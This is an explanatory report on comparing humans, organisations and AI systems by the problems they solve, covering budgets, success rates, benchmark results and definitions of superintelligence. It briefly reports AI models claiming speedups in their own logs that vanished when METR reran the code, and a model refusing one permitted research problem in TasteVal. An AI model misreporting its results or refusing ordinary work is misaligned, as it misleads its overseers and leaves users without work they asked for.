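# Comparing the intelligence of humans, organisations and AI systems by the problems they solve

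## Why compare intelligence by problems solved

The best-known measure of intelligence is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. An IQ test consists of verbal and visual puzzles, and a person's score shows how far above or below the average for their age they performed. An organisation such as an aircraft manufacturer has no age group, and it could take the test only by having an employee answer the questions, in which case the score would be the employee's. An AI model can answer the questions itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, report that current language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) can beat the human average on such tests, but they think this settles very little about how intelligent the models are. Skill at these puzzles may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but that correlation need not hold in machines.

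So there is no accepted scale for comparing a person, an aircraft maker and an AI model. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, lists better "substrate-independent" measures among its suggested research projects, meaning measures that apply equally whether neurons, employees or computer chips do the work. An alternative that needs no scale is to find out which problems each of two things can solve and check whether one set contains the other. If one can solve every problem the other can, and more besides, it is in a plain sense the more intelligent of the two. If each can solve problems the other can't, the comparison supports only a weaker conclusion.

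### Information problems and solvers

The comparison covers information problems, those whose solution is a piece of information. An aircraft maker faces every kind. It may need an answer to whether a certain alloy turns brittle at minus 50 degrees, a prediction of the fuel a new model will burn between Madrid and Lima, a proof that the autopilot can never issue two contradictory commands, a plan for assembling the fuselage in the right order, and a design for the wing. As a rule of thumb, a problem belongs in the comparison if its solution could be sent by email.

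The definition covers finding a solution but not physically carrying it out, so it excludes riveting a wing together. Physical work can still be a means of finding a solution, as when a firm tests a scale model in a wind tunnel to learn how much lift a wing gives.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that intelligence can be separated from bodily ability. Their example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Replying to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the comment in the philosophy blog Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, and that some of those tasks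 involve controlling a body. He seems right that this is inconsistent. His objection doesn't apply to a definition that excludes bodily tasks from the start, but such a definition can't be used to assess dexterity.

Limiting the definition to information problems excludes less than it seems to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel name vision and five-finger grasping among the capacities that require intelligence but are hard to group with verbal puzzles. The definition still covers vision, because a judgement about which objects are where is information. It also covers the part of grasping that involves working out where the fingers should go, though not the act of closing them. It is too narrow for anyone who thinks that a violinist's intelligence is partly in the hands.

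A solver is any party to the comparison: a person, an organisation, an AI system, or some combination of these. An organisation is a group of people who coordinate for some purpose, together with the information technology they use. It is natural to speak of organisations solving problems, and *Artificial Organisations* (2026) explains that they exist because individuals cannot solve complex problems alone. The definition includes the technology because it does part of the solving. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites research on navigation in which a whole system of people, instruments and procedures, rather than an individual mind, often computed the solution. An aircraft maker without its simulation software is a different solver, which can do less. Similarly, an AI model that a firm uses in its daily work is part of the firm, so a comparison between "the firm" and "the model"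 needs to state whether the firm may use the model.

### The comparison

Comparing two solvers requires a fixed set of problems, called the problem class, and the same budget of time, money, computation, tools and outside help for both. One solver is unambiguously superior if it solves every problem in the class that the other solves and at least one more. If each solves a problem that the other does not, the two are incomparable. One may still be partially superior, meaning that it does better on some of the problems, or better overall under a chosen weighting of the problems.

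An aircraft maker is almost unambiguously superior to any one of its engineers. If it asks her and listens, the firm can solve any problem she can, and it can also design an airliner, which she cannot do alone. How a person compares with a pocket calculator depends on the time budget. With paper and a free week, a careful person can do any sum the calculator can, along with countless things it cannot, so she is unambiguously superior. With one second per problem, the calculator wins every long multiplication but still cannot do some things she can, so the two are incomparable.

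Writers on AI often reason along these lines without stating a definition. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a reference page from 2016, grades machine performance within a class of problems on a scale from subhuman to optimal. A machine at "par-human", the level just above subhuman, is "better in some places and worse in others". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes superintelligence by intellectual feats that no human, or even collection of humans, can perform. A machine needs such feats to be unambiguously superior, but it is easy to forget the separate condition that it must also solve every problem people already solve.

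In the unambiguous case, where one solver can solve every problem another can and more, we can rank them without choosing weights for the problems. Any two scoring models that simply add up weighted successes will agree about who is ahead, provided they give every problem a positive weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the alternative, which is to sort cognitive work into types, give each type a weight, measure a system on all of them and combine the results. The system might then have an intelligence of 3.56 on Model X and a very different score on Model Y, even though the two models are about equally plausible.

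Agreement is possible only about a given class of problems, and the choice of class is open to dispute. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* proposes counting only the skills that bear on an entity's own goals, so that a company's failure to compose music does not count against it. That may suit judging one entity by itself, but two solvers with different goals would be judged on different classes of problems, leaving nothing to compare.

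### Other kinds of definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects 71 definitions from dictionaries, expert groups, psychologists and AI researchers. Counting four words in them, with any ending, gives a rough picture of what people have taken intelligence to be.

| Origin of the definitions | Number | "problem" | "goal" | "learn" | "adapt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
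| Dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups | 18 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 71 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 14 |

Of the 71 definitions, 21 mention either "problem" or "goal", and none uses both. The count misses some definitions that describe problem solving in other words, such as that of the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who wrote of rapidly finding "an adequate solution" in an immense search space. Even so, learning comes up more often than problems or goals do, mostly because of the dictionary definitions, and a definition based on problems solved does not count learning separately.

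Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds mental tests, treats intelligence as an ability that test results reveal. The bluntest definition in the collection is Edwin Boring's, from 1923: "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." A statement signed by 52 experts is more informative, and describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Psychometrics and comparison by problems solved both use problems, but for different purposes. Psychologists use them as evidence of an underlying ability, and choose the ones that best bring out differences between people. In a comparison by problems solved, the problems themselves are of interest, and one that no human could ever solve is as suitable as any other. *A Definition of AGI* applies the psychometric approach to machines, with human cognition as the standard.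 This makes sense for judging how close a machine has come to a person, but it is less useful for assessing an organisation such as an aircraft maker, or a machine whose best work lies outside the human range.

AI researchers mostly define intelligence in terms of goals. Legg and Hutter looked for what these definitions had in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also expressed as a formula. This definition is broader than problem solving as this report uses the term, because it covers goals such as surviving a winter or winning an election, which depend on strength, money and luck as well as information. It also requires the solver to have goals, or at least to act as if it had them, whereas an information problem can come from someone else. Chen and colleagues compare current language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood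 as a system that gives accurate answers only when consulted. Such an oracle might solve many problems without pursuing any goals.

Definitions of intelligence as adaptation emphasise change. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, as quoted by Legg and Hutter, defines intelligence as effective adaptation to the environment, whether by changing oneself, changing the environment or finding a new one. The AI researcher Pei Wang adds that the system must adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system with vast expertise that never changes could solve many problems but adapt poorly. The two standards differ less if the problems are new to the solver, and two psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection, Bingham and Anderson, restrict the problem class in this way by defining intelligence in terms of solving new or novel problems.

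The last family defines intelligence as a way of processing information. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) describes it as the resolution of uncertainty to produce a result or reach a goal, and divides it into solving, which resolves the uncertainty, and planning, which breaks a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals. *Intelligence as information processing* (Gershenson, 2021) counts an agent as intelligent if it transforms information to increase its "satisfaction", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far it has fulfilled its goals. Both describe how a solver gets from the question to the result. Comparing solvers by the problems they solve needs only the result, so it doesn't require a theory of how solvers work, but it also cannot explain why one does better than another.

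### Ignoring what a solver consists of

Gershenson makes the fullest case for judging intelligence without regard to what a system is made of. He argues that because intelligence has no agreed definition, asking whether brains, insect swarms or computers have it leads nowhere. He proposes comparing how these systems are organised, and describing that organisation in terms of information. The popular picture of the brain as a computer fits a swarm badly, because a swarm has no single brain and processes information throughout the colony. A description in terms of information fits both, and Gershenson extends it to cells, societies and cultures. In his earlier formal work, systems made of different materials need not differ in cognitive ability in theory, but he writes that in practice brains process information far faster than swarms and scale far better. Material can therefore help explain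 how well a system performs, even though it is not part of the standard for judging that performance.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence only by external behaviour, a definition that organisations easily meet. An ant colony finds and exploits food better than any single ant could. Companies make products that require more skills than any individual could master, and organisations build computers every day that are too complicated for any human to understand. The textbook calls human society, viewed as an agent, "arguably the most intelligent agent known". The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), comes close to ranking corporations, governments and religions as highly, though others disagree. If intelligence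 is measured by problems solved, the claim about society is almost true by definition, because society can solve whatever any person or company can. It is doubtful, though, that society can be viewed as an agent, because it is hard to see how one would give it a problem and wait for an answer, as one can with an engineer or a firm.

Comparing intelligence by problems solved also has a practical benefit. A textbook on AI safety from CeSIA, a French research centre, points out that a system able to plan, manipulate or deceive poses the same risks whether it does so through "true intelligence" or through sophisticated pattern matching. Someone deciding whether to connect such a system to a bank's computers most urgently needs to know what it can do, and can find out by testing it.

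This neutrality has limits. *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* (2024) accepts that all standard evaluations of human intelligence, including those of social and emotional intelligence, amount to problem solving, but argues that they are of little value for a general definition. Cultures differ over which problems are legitimate and which solutions are proper, so what one culture considers wise another may consider stupid. A problem class can remove this ambiguity by stating what counts as a solution, but somebody still has to choose the class, and that choice may reflect a particular culture.

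The paper's other example comes from Mark Levi's book *The Mathematical Mechanic*, which collects cases where measuring a physical system gives the solution to a mathematical problem. We would normally credit the solution to the mathematician, who chose the apparatus, set it up and knew how to read it, rather than to the apparatus. This requires deciding what counts as part of the solver before making the comparison, because there is no natural boundary around it. Gershenson acknowledges that his own approach also needs an observer to define an agent's goals, boundaries and scale.

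## What counts as solving a problem

Whether a solver "can solve" a problem depends on more than what we count as part of the solver. For example, whether an engineer can work out the lift of a wing depends on which wing it is, how accurate the figure has to be, how often she may get it wrong, and whether she has an afternoon, or a year and a wind tunnel. Until someone specifies these details, the claim that she can do it is neither true nor false.

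### The four settings

A definite claim that a solver solves a problem specifies four settings: the problem p, the standard q a solution must meet, the required success rate r, and the budget b. The solver solves p on those settings if its probability of producing a solution that meets q within budget b is at least r. Its solved set is all the problems in the class for which this holds.

A stricter standard or a higher required success rate can only shrink a solved set. A larger budget normally can only enlarge it, because the solver can leave the extra unused. But two solvers' sets can change by different amounts, so changing one setting can reverse a comparison. For example, Ana might get each of ten problems right in 60% of her attempts, while Ben gets five of them right in 95% of his and never gets the others right. At a required rate of 50%, Ana solves all ten and Ben solves five, so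 she is unambiguously superior. At 90%, Ben is unambiguously superior, because he still solves his five and Ana solves none.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster. Each model made eight attempts per task, with 4 to 18 hours for each. On the benchmark's scale, 0% is the solution the model starts with and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with an average of 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 41.6%. The choice of tasks, the number of attempts, the time limit and the scale all affect this order.

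| Setting | Change | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Count only software engineering instead of only scientific computing | Opus 5.5 takes second place from Astra |
| Standard | Score the test cases the models could see instead of the hidden ones | Gemini 4 Argon rises from eighth place to fifth |
| Success rate | Take the best of eight attempts instead of the average | Opus 5.5 goes from 2.6 points behind Astra to 0.1 ahead |
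| Budget | Cut the time limit to a small fraction | Astra overtakes Fable 5.2 |

A lead of 0.1 points means little. Picking the best of eight attempts requires already knowing their scores. Cole and his co-authors found that an agent using its own tests to choose gets only about half of the gain from picking the best.

The standard for a solution matters most when a solver can mistake luck for progress. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had six of them work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time it takes to train a small language model to a fixed quality. The starting record was about 85 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 improved on it according to their own logs, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their programs. Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain, and rejected changes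 too closely fitted to the exact target to be useful elsewhere. Whether GPT-5 solved the problem of speeding up training therefore depends on whether its own log is sufficient evidence.

AI researchers often set the required success rate at 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in the hours a person would need. Whether half the time is good enough depends on how easy it is to spot a wrong solution. If checking is easy, a solver that succeeds in half of its independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of producing a solution that can be identified as correct within seven tries. Without a way to check, nobody can tell which of the seven attempts succeeded. In a separate note on measuring ability, METR (2026) suggests counting "nines" of reliability where errors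 have serious consequences, so that 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. By that count, moving from 99% to 99.9% is a much larger gain than moving from 40% to 45%.

### How the budget decides the winner

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, gives a reason for including a resource budget in a definition of intelligence. Natural selection produced every living thing, but it had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10^44 experiments. Human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would do far better, so a definition that ignored resources would overrate natural selection. His first idea was to divide what a mind achieves by the resources it uses. He concedes that this is crude, since a mind that achieves twice as much as another with twice the resources may well be better designed, even though the ratio is the same. He thinks it may still be possible to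 rank one mind above another if it does better with the same resources, though some pairs would have no ranking.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested using a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for each level of input. METR's two notes apply much the same idea to people and AI agents, plotting the score of each against what it spends. If the curves cross, whether people or AI agents score higher depends on the budget.

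RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, gave AI agents and human experts the same AI research problems. According to METR, the agents scored higher than the experts on small time budgets and lower on large ones. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *PaperBench*, which asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Attempts were marked against a total of 8,316 criteria developed with the papers' authors. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 was compared with the best of three attempts by people with doctorates in machine learning. o1 led early on, but the people overtook it after 24 hours and reached 41.4% by 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. If solving a paper means scoring at least 35%, the people solved these three on average and o1 didn't. o1 would still have been the better choice for someone who needed results the same day.

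The crossing point can also be measured in money, though less certainly. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the human cost of each 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. At that cost, human work overtook Opus 4.8 at a budget of about $3,300. The crossing point would fall to $120 if the cost were $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it were $10,000. A budget of $5,000 would therefore be better spent on people if the cost were $1,000 or $2,500, but on the AI model if it were $10,000. Yudkowsky had warned that using market prices only passes the problem of valuing resources on to someone else. If wages doubled, an AI model would overtake people at some budgets without having become better at the work.

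By October 2026, human experts no longer caught up with AI models on at least one set of tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, including the selection of training data for language models. The study was designed to isolate the skill of deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them, so neither the models nor the experts wrote the code. They described each experiment in words, and the same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, ran it and reported the results. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single processor or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first. At least two experts tried each problem, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

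Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is a large lead in efficiency, but its lead in final results was small. When both sides had the full 40 hours, its improvement on a naive solution was only about 14% larger than the experts'.

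The researchers saw no clear evidence that the experts would have come out ahead with more time, and limiting them to the same spending as the AI would have hurt their results badly. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for an expert's time, $282 pays for a little over two hours.

The experts might have done better relative to AI if the problems had not come with a quick and reliable score for every attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 (slightly above the experts) to 0.54 (well below them). But the experts had worked with the score available, and a drop on only four problems could be chance.

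Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data, which is reasonable for measuring skill and made little difference to the result. But for someone choosing a solver, a refused problem counts as unsolved.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, describes three forms that an intelligence greater than ours could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, but is not necessarily faster at the work people can do.

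A faster person can also solve the problems they would otherwise have needed a later deadline to solve, while a larger group can solve more of the problems that split into parts for many minds to work on at once. The summary gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. This suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, except that groups often bring together people with different knowledge.

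Higher-quality intelligence can solve problems that the original solver could not, however much time it had or however many others like it helped. A thousand chimpanzees would not design an airliner in a thousand years. This distinction is harder to make between people and machines, because what people "cannot do in practice" depends on how much time and help they have.

Bostrom also separates what a solver can do as it stands, its "direct reach", from what it could do by first building something else, its "indirect reach". The three forms differ in direct reach, but he argues that their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually create the other two.

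The difference between the two kinds of reach depends on the budget. An aircraft maker that cannot predict the airflow around an unusual wing this month may be able to do so after spending three years on new simulation software. The problem is then in its solved set on a four-year budget but not on a one-month budget. If the budget is unlimited, we can infer very little about a solver's intelligence from its indirect reach. Natural selection eventually produced human engineers, so its indirect reach includes everything they can design. A comparison therefore has to count the time and money spent on building as part of the solver's budget.

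### Whether better equipment is more intelligence

One could object that speed and memory are only equipment. A machine that goes through the same mental operations as a person a million times faster would then be better equipped but no more intelligent, just as an engineer doesn't become more intelligent when her firm buys her a faster computer.

An engineer with a new computer seems to be part of a more capable solver, but to compare her with a colleague we would give both of them the same computer, as Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models and the experts the same programmer and the same processor. It is harder to see how to do this with a machine whose speed is part of how it thinks. We could slow it down to human pace, but the result would be a different solver that nobody is going to use.

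A patient person with enough paper could in principle carry out every step a processor does in an hour, but would not live long enough to finish. This limit counts against a defender of the objection who replies that the computer solves nothing new because a person could do the same steps. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that a lifetime is well under a million hours. At one step per second, a person would need a million hours to do 3.6 billion steps, which a processor doing a billion steps per second finishes in less than four seconds.

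Equipment can also change how a solver works. Griffiths traces much of human thinking to three limits: short lives, a single brain with fixed computing capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. He argues that we break problems into subgoals because we can't compute all the way to the end. In his clearest example, Rubik's cube, the fastest human solvers memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves, use subgoals such as finishing one side, and need around 50 moves. With enough computing, researchers have found the shortest route from every position, which never takes more than 20 moves, and stored the routes in a gigantic table. People and the table both meet the standard of unscrambling the cube, but only the table reliably meets the standard of doing so by the shortest route.

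*TasteVal* has some evidence on how extra computation affects a single model. On its low reasoning setting, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58, clearly below the experts. On the maximum setting, where it generates far more text before acting, the multiplier was 1.29, but the interval ran from 0.69 to 2.33, so it may not have passed them.

Whether equipment counts as intelligence thus depends partly on whether the budget is measured in hours or computing steps. Faster chips let a system solve more problems in a fixed number of hours, but not in a fixed number of steps, so the objection holds when the budget is measured in steps. Hours are the better unit for someone who needs an answer by Friday, and steps are better for someone who wants to know which of two machines has the better method.

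### Where a solver ends

Deciding who solved a problem also requires deciding what counts as part of the solver. A person who keeps her calculations in a notebook can solve longer problems than she can in her head, and it would be odd to take the notebook away before testing her. But if a colleague wrote the solutions in it, some of the credit belongs to the colleague. We can test what the notebook contributes by giving it to someone else. If anyone who can read could then solve the problem, the notebook contained the solution, but if only its owner can use it, it is closer to being part of her memory.

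With unrestricted search, a model or a person can "solve" any problem whose solution somebody has published. This may be what a user wants, but it hides what the model itself contributes. Starace and his co-authors let their agents browse the web but barred them from the original authors' code, and gave a score of zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that used forbidden sources. Cole and colleagues gave every model the same copy of the web, dated 1 October 2026, and allowed no downloads of software or data.

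Hiring is the hardest case. If a firm may hire anyone during the test, its solved set includes nearly every problem that experts for hire can solve at a price it can afford. A rich individual with the same money could hire the same people, so the two would differ only in knowing whom to hire and being able to use the answer. To compare the firm as it is today, we would fix its staff at the start and treat later recruits as outside help. To compare what the firm could achieve in a year, we would let it hire and charge the salaries to its budget. Either comparison is fair if the other side gets the same terms.

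Griffiths gives reasons to doubt that even an individual has a natural boundary. When a problem is too big for one lifetime or one brain, people create institutions to pool what they learn. Division of labour lets individuals specialise, and writing preserves results beyond a single life. He sees the same principles behind modern corporations and scientific journals. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites a stronger claim by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, that the unit of adaptive intelligence is a "collective brain" rather than the individual mind. An engineer alone in a room still uses numerals, calculus and material tables that other people worked out. Removing everything she got from others would mean removing her education, and perhaps her language.

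There is no individual baseline free of institutions. Individuals still contribute something, since two engineers with the same education and the same library can differ greatly in what they solve. A machine might not need institutions of its own. Griffiths notes that machines, unlike people, can copy data directly from one to another, and may therefore do without some of the arrangements people need. But current language models have already absorbed much of what human institutions wrote down, so a test of a person against a model compares two solvers that both draw on those institutions in different ways.

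### A rule for fair comparison

Even a careful experiment should state the boundary and the budget for both sides. *PaperBench* compared AI alone with people who could use AI assistants. In *TasteVal*, the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, but an AI wrote their code. Its human baseline combines the best attempt on each of eight problems, so it is probably a stronger solver than any one of the 24 experts.

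Stating the budget means listing everything that either side may use up, including working hours, experiments, paid help and failed attempts. METR recommends counting all of these and telling both people and agents the budget and the scoring rule before they start, because people and AI models alike plan differently for a day than for a week. The Claude models that Cole and colleagues tested stopped on their own after using about the same share of whatever time limit they had, so their score one hour into a longer run may not match their score in a one-hour test.

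Often nobody knows in advance which budget is right, so it is better to compare the solvers at several. A lead that holds at budgets from an hour to a month is much better evidence of superiority than one that appears only at a single deadline.

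## Unambiguous superiority: solving everything the other solves and more

Once the problem class, the standard, the success rate and the budget are fixed, each solver A has a definite solved set, S(A). Solver A is unambiguously superior to solver B if S(B) is a proper subset of S(A), meaning that A solves every problem B solves and at least one more.

Unambiguous superiority is transitive, so if A is superior to B and B is superior to C, then A is superior to C. A solves everything B solves, which includes everything C solves. A also solves something B cannot, and C cannot solve it either, because B solves everything C solves. For example, if an aircraft maker is superior to its chief engineer, and she is superior to her apprentice, then the firm is superior to the apprentice, and there is no need to test them against each other.

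But many pairs can't be ranked this way. In this example, an engineer, an aircraft maker and an AI system attempt four problems, with invented results.

| Problem | Engineer | Aircraft maker | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the fuel a model will burn between Madrid and Lima | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Work out which cabin layout passengers will prefer | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Design the wing | no | yes | yes |
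| 4. Prove that the autopilot never issues contradictory commands | no | no | yes |

The aircraft maker is unambiguously superior to the engineer. The AI system solves more problems than the engineer, but it fails on problem 2, which the engineer solves, so the two are incomparable. The AI system and the aircraft maker are also incomparable, because of the two, only the aircraft maker solves problem 2 and only the AI system solves problem 4. Incomparable does not mean equal. If the AI system were equal to both the engineer and the aircraft maker, those two would have to be equal to each other, and they are not.

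Removing problem 2 would make the AI system superior to both of the others, and removing problem 4 would do the same for the firm. Adding problems can break a tie, but it cannot make two incomparable solvers comparable, because each will still have solved something the other could not. Large classes therefore tend to leave more pairs unranked. Suppose that two solvers each have an independent 50% chance of solving each problem. The probability that one is superior to the other is then 2 × (0.75ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ), where n is the number of problems. This is 51% for four problems and 0.6% for twenty. Real solvers can be ranked more often than this, since a problem that is hard for one is often hard for others too.

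### Graded scores

Solutions to some problems, such as designing a wing, are usually better or worse rather than just right or wrong. If solutions are scored, A is unambiguously superior to B when it scores at least as high on every problem and higher on at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this condition in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to compare agents that collect rewards in an environment. They call an agent "Pareto optimal" if no other agent is superior to it in this sense.

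The graded version is stricter than a comparison at one pass mark, because A must do at least as well as B at every mark. Ana and Ben swapped places when the required success rate rose from 50% to 90%, so they are incomparable under the graded version.

Strict requirements are also sensitive to chance. Suppose a firm is slightly better than its engineer on each of 20 problems, but a noisy test puts the engineer ahead on any one of them 5% of the time. The firm would lead on all 20 in only 36% of tests. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence against superiority unless it recurs when the test is repeated.

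### Why the problem class must be restricted

It would be convenient to avoid choosing a class by comparing solvers over all possible problems, but then nobody would be superior to anybody.

A problem consists of a question and a scoring rule that determines which answers count as solutions. Suppose A and B answer some question differently, A with *a* and B with *b*. Only A solves the problem if the rule accepts just *a*, and only B solves it if the rule accepts just *b*. The class of all problems includes both versions, so A and B are incomparable. Two solvers that never answer differently solve the same problems and are tied. Over all possible scoring rules, then, no solver ranks above another, even if one is a great mathematician and the other gives the same answer to every question.

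The argument also works for solvers whose answers vary between attempts. If A gives a particular answer more often than B does, B must give the other answers more often in total. A therefore succeeds more often under a rule that accepts only that answer, and B succeeds more often under a rule that accepts only the others.

Leike and Hutter proved the counterpart for agents. They imagine an environment that treats two agents identically until they first act differently, then gives one of them the maximum reward for ever and the other nothing. For any agent and any rival, there is such an environment in which the agent outscores the rival, so every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. This undermined an earlier result about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed as an ideal of general intelligence. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that AIXI is Pareto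 optimal and presents this as a necessary condition for being an optimal agent, but every agent meets that condition. Excluding complicated environments doesn't help, because the ones used in the proof are simple.

In practice, rigged scoring rules are easy to recognise. Nobody who asks for 7 × 8 would accept a rule that counts 54 as correct. A usable class of problems includes only those where the question and the facts determine what counts as a solution, regardless of what the solvers answer.

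### Passwords and questions about oneself

Some problems with a fair scoring rule still prevent almost any solver from being ranked above another. For example, "What is Maria's password?" has one correct answer, which Maria knows and her employer does not. Everybody has private knowledge like this, such as what they dreamed last night. If such questions count, no company or AI system can be unambiguously superior to any person.

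The natural remedy is to leave these questions out or give both sides the information. If Maria's employer had the password, there would be nothing left to solve, so the question tests what a solver has been told rather than what it can work out. The distinction is less clear for a nurse who has spent twenty years on one ward. Her judgement about a patient depends partly on things she has noticed but never written down, and excluding every problem that draws on them would understate what she can do.

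A solver can also fail because the question is about its own answer. Ana can't correctly answer "Will Ana answer 'no' to this question?" because if she answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if she answers "yes", it was "no". Ben can get it right by waiting to see what she says. Likewise, Ana can correctly answer the same question about Ben, but he can't. Two such questions are enough to make any two solvers incomparable, so a class should exclude questions whose correct answer depends on what one of the competitors replies. Some practical problems have the same structure, such as forecasting a price when an investment bank's published forecast moves that price.

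The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied a similar idea to learning machines, and Belot (2020) quotes and extends his result in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. A machine receives an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guesses each digit before it appears. It learns the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. For any such machine there is a sequence it cannot learn. The simplest example is the sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the machine's guess. But another machine can learn that sequence and everything the first machine can learn. Belot's version of this second machine follows the first one's guesses until it makes a mistake, then switches to a method designed for the new sequence, and switches between the two after every further mistake. The switching stops if either method eventually gets the sequence right.

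One machine can therefore be unambiguously superior to another over this class, but no machine is the best, because every machine has a superior. Each machine also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess and learns none of the sequences that the original learns.

The superior machine exists only because the standard allows early mistakes. If a machine had to guess every digit correctly from the start, it could succeed on only one sequence, the one its own guesses produce. Any two machines would then be either tied or incomparable.

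### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known results comparing methods over all possible problems are the "no-free-lunch" theorems from the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods of searching or learning perform equally well on average.

For example, suppose each of three closed boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, the first coin turns up in the first box opened in four arrangements, in the second in two, and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. Cleverness doesn't help, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help the searcher predict what is in another.

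The averages are equal, so no method is unambiguously superior over all such problems. A method that did at least as well as another on every problem and better on at least one would have a higher average. The argument about scoring rules reached the same conclusion by varying the rule while the question stayed the same, whereas this argument varies the world and always uses an honest rule.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers whether the theorems make a formal definition of intelligence impossible by showing that no method can be above average on all problems. It argues that intelligence concerns only the problems that arise in worlds with regularities. A method can be better than others at those problems while being worse in completely irregular worlds.

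This seems right, but Wolpert adds that a method has to fit the particular regularities of the world, so knowing that regularities exist is not enough to show which method is better. For example, a searcher who has found one coin should try the neighbouring boxes if coins tend to lie close together, but those are the worst places to look if coins tend to lie apart.

Wolpert gives the example of choosing between theories by testing them on new data. Averaged over all possible worlds, a scientist who always chose the theory that did *worst* on the new data would do just as well. No scientist would work like that, yet according to Wolpert nobody has managed to state formally the assumption about the world that justifies choosing the theory that does best. Restricting the class to realistic problems relies on a similar assumption, which is hard to state but hardly anyone disputes.

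### How definitions of superintelligence loosen the demand

Definitions of superintelligence usually compare machines with people across broad areas of ability, called domains, rather than problem by problem. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) required a machine to outperform the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain". His later book of the same title, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, asks only for "virtually all domains of interest". In a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) quotes a still looser version, "many very general cognitive domains". He explains that the definition needs many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, such as arithmetic and chess. A definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, covers all relevant domains.

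| Definition | Domains | Required lead over people |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2009 essay | every significant one | vast |
| Bostrom's book, quoted by AISafety.info | virtually all of interest | great |
| Bostrom, quoted by Wilks | many very general ones | great |
| EA Forum | all relevant ones | vast |
| Yudkowsky | all cognitive ones | significant, or none where play is already perfect |

Words like "significant" and "relevant" restrict the problem class and would presumably exclude Maria's password. "Virtually all" weakens the requirement more, because a machine can qualify even if people remain better at something.

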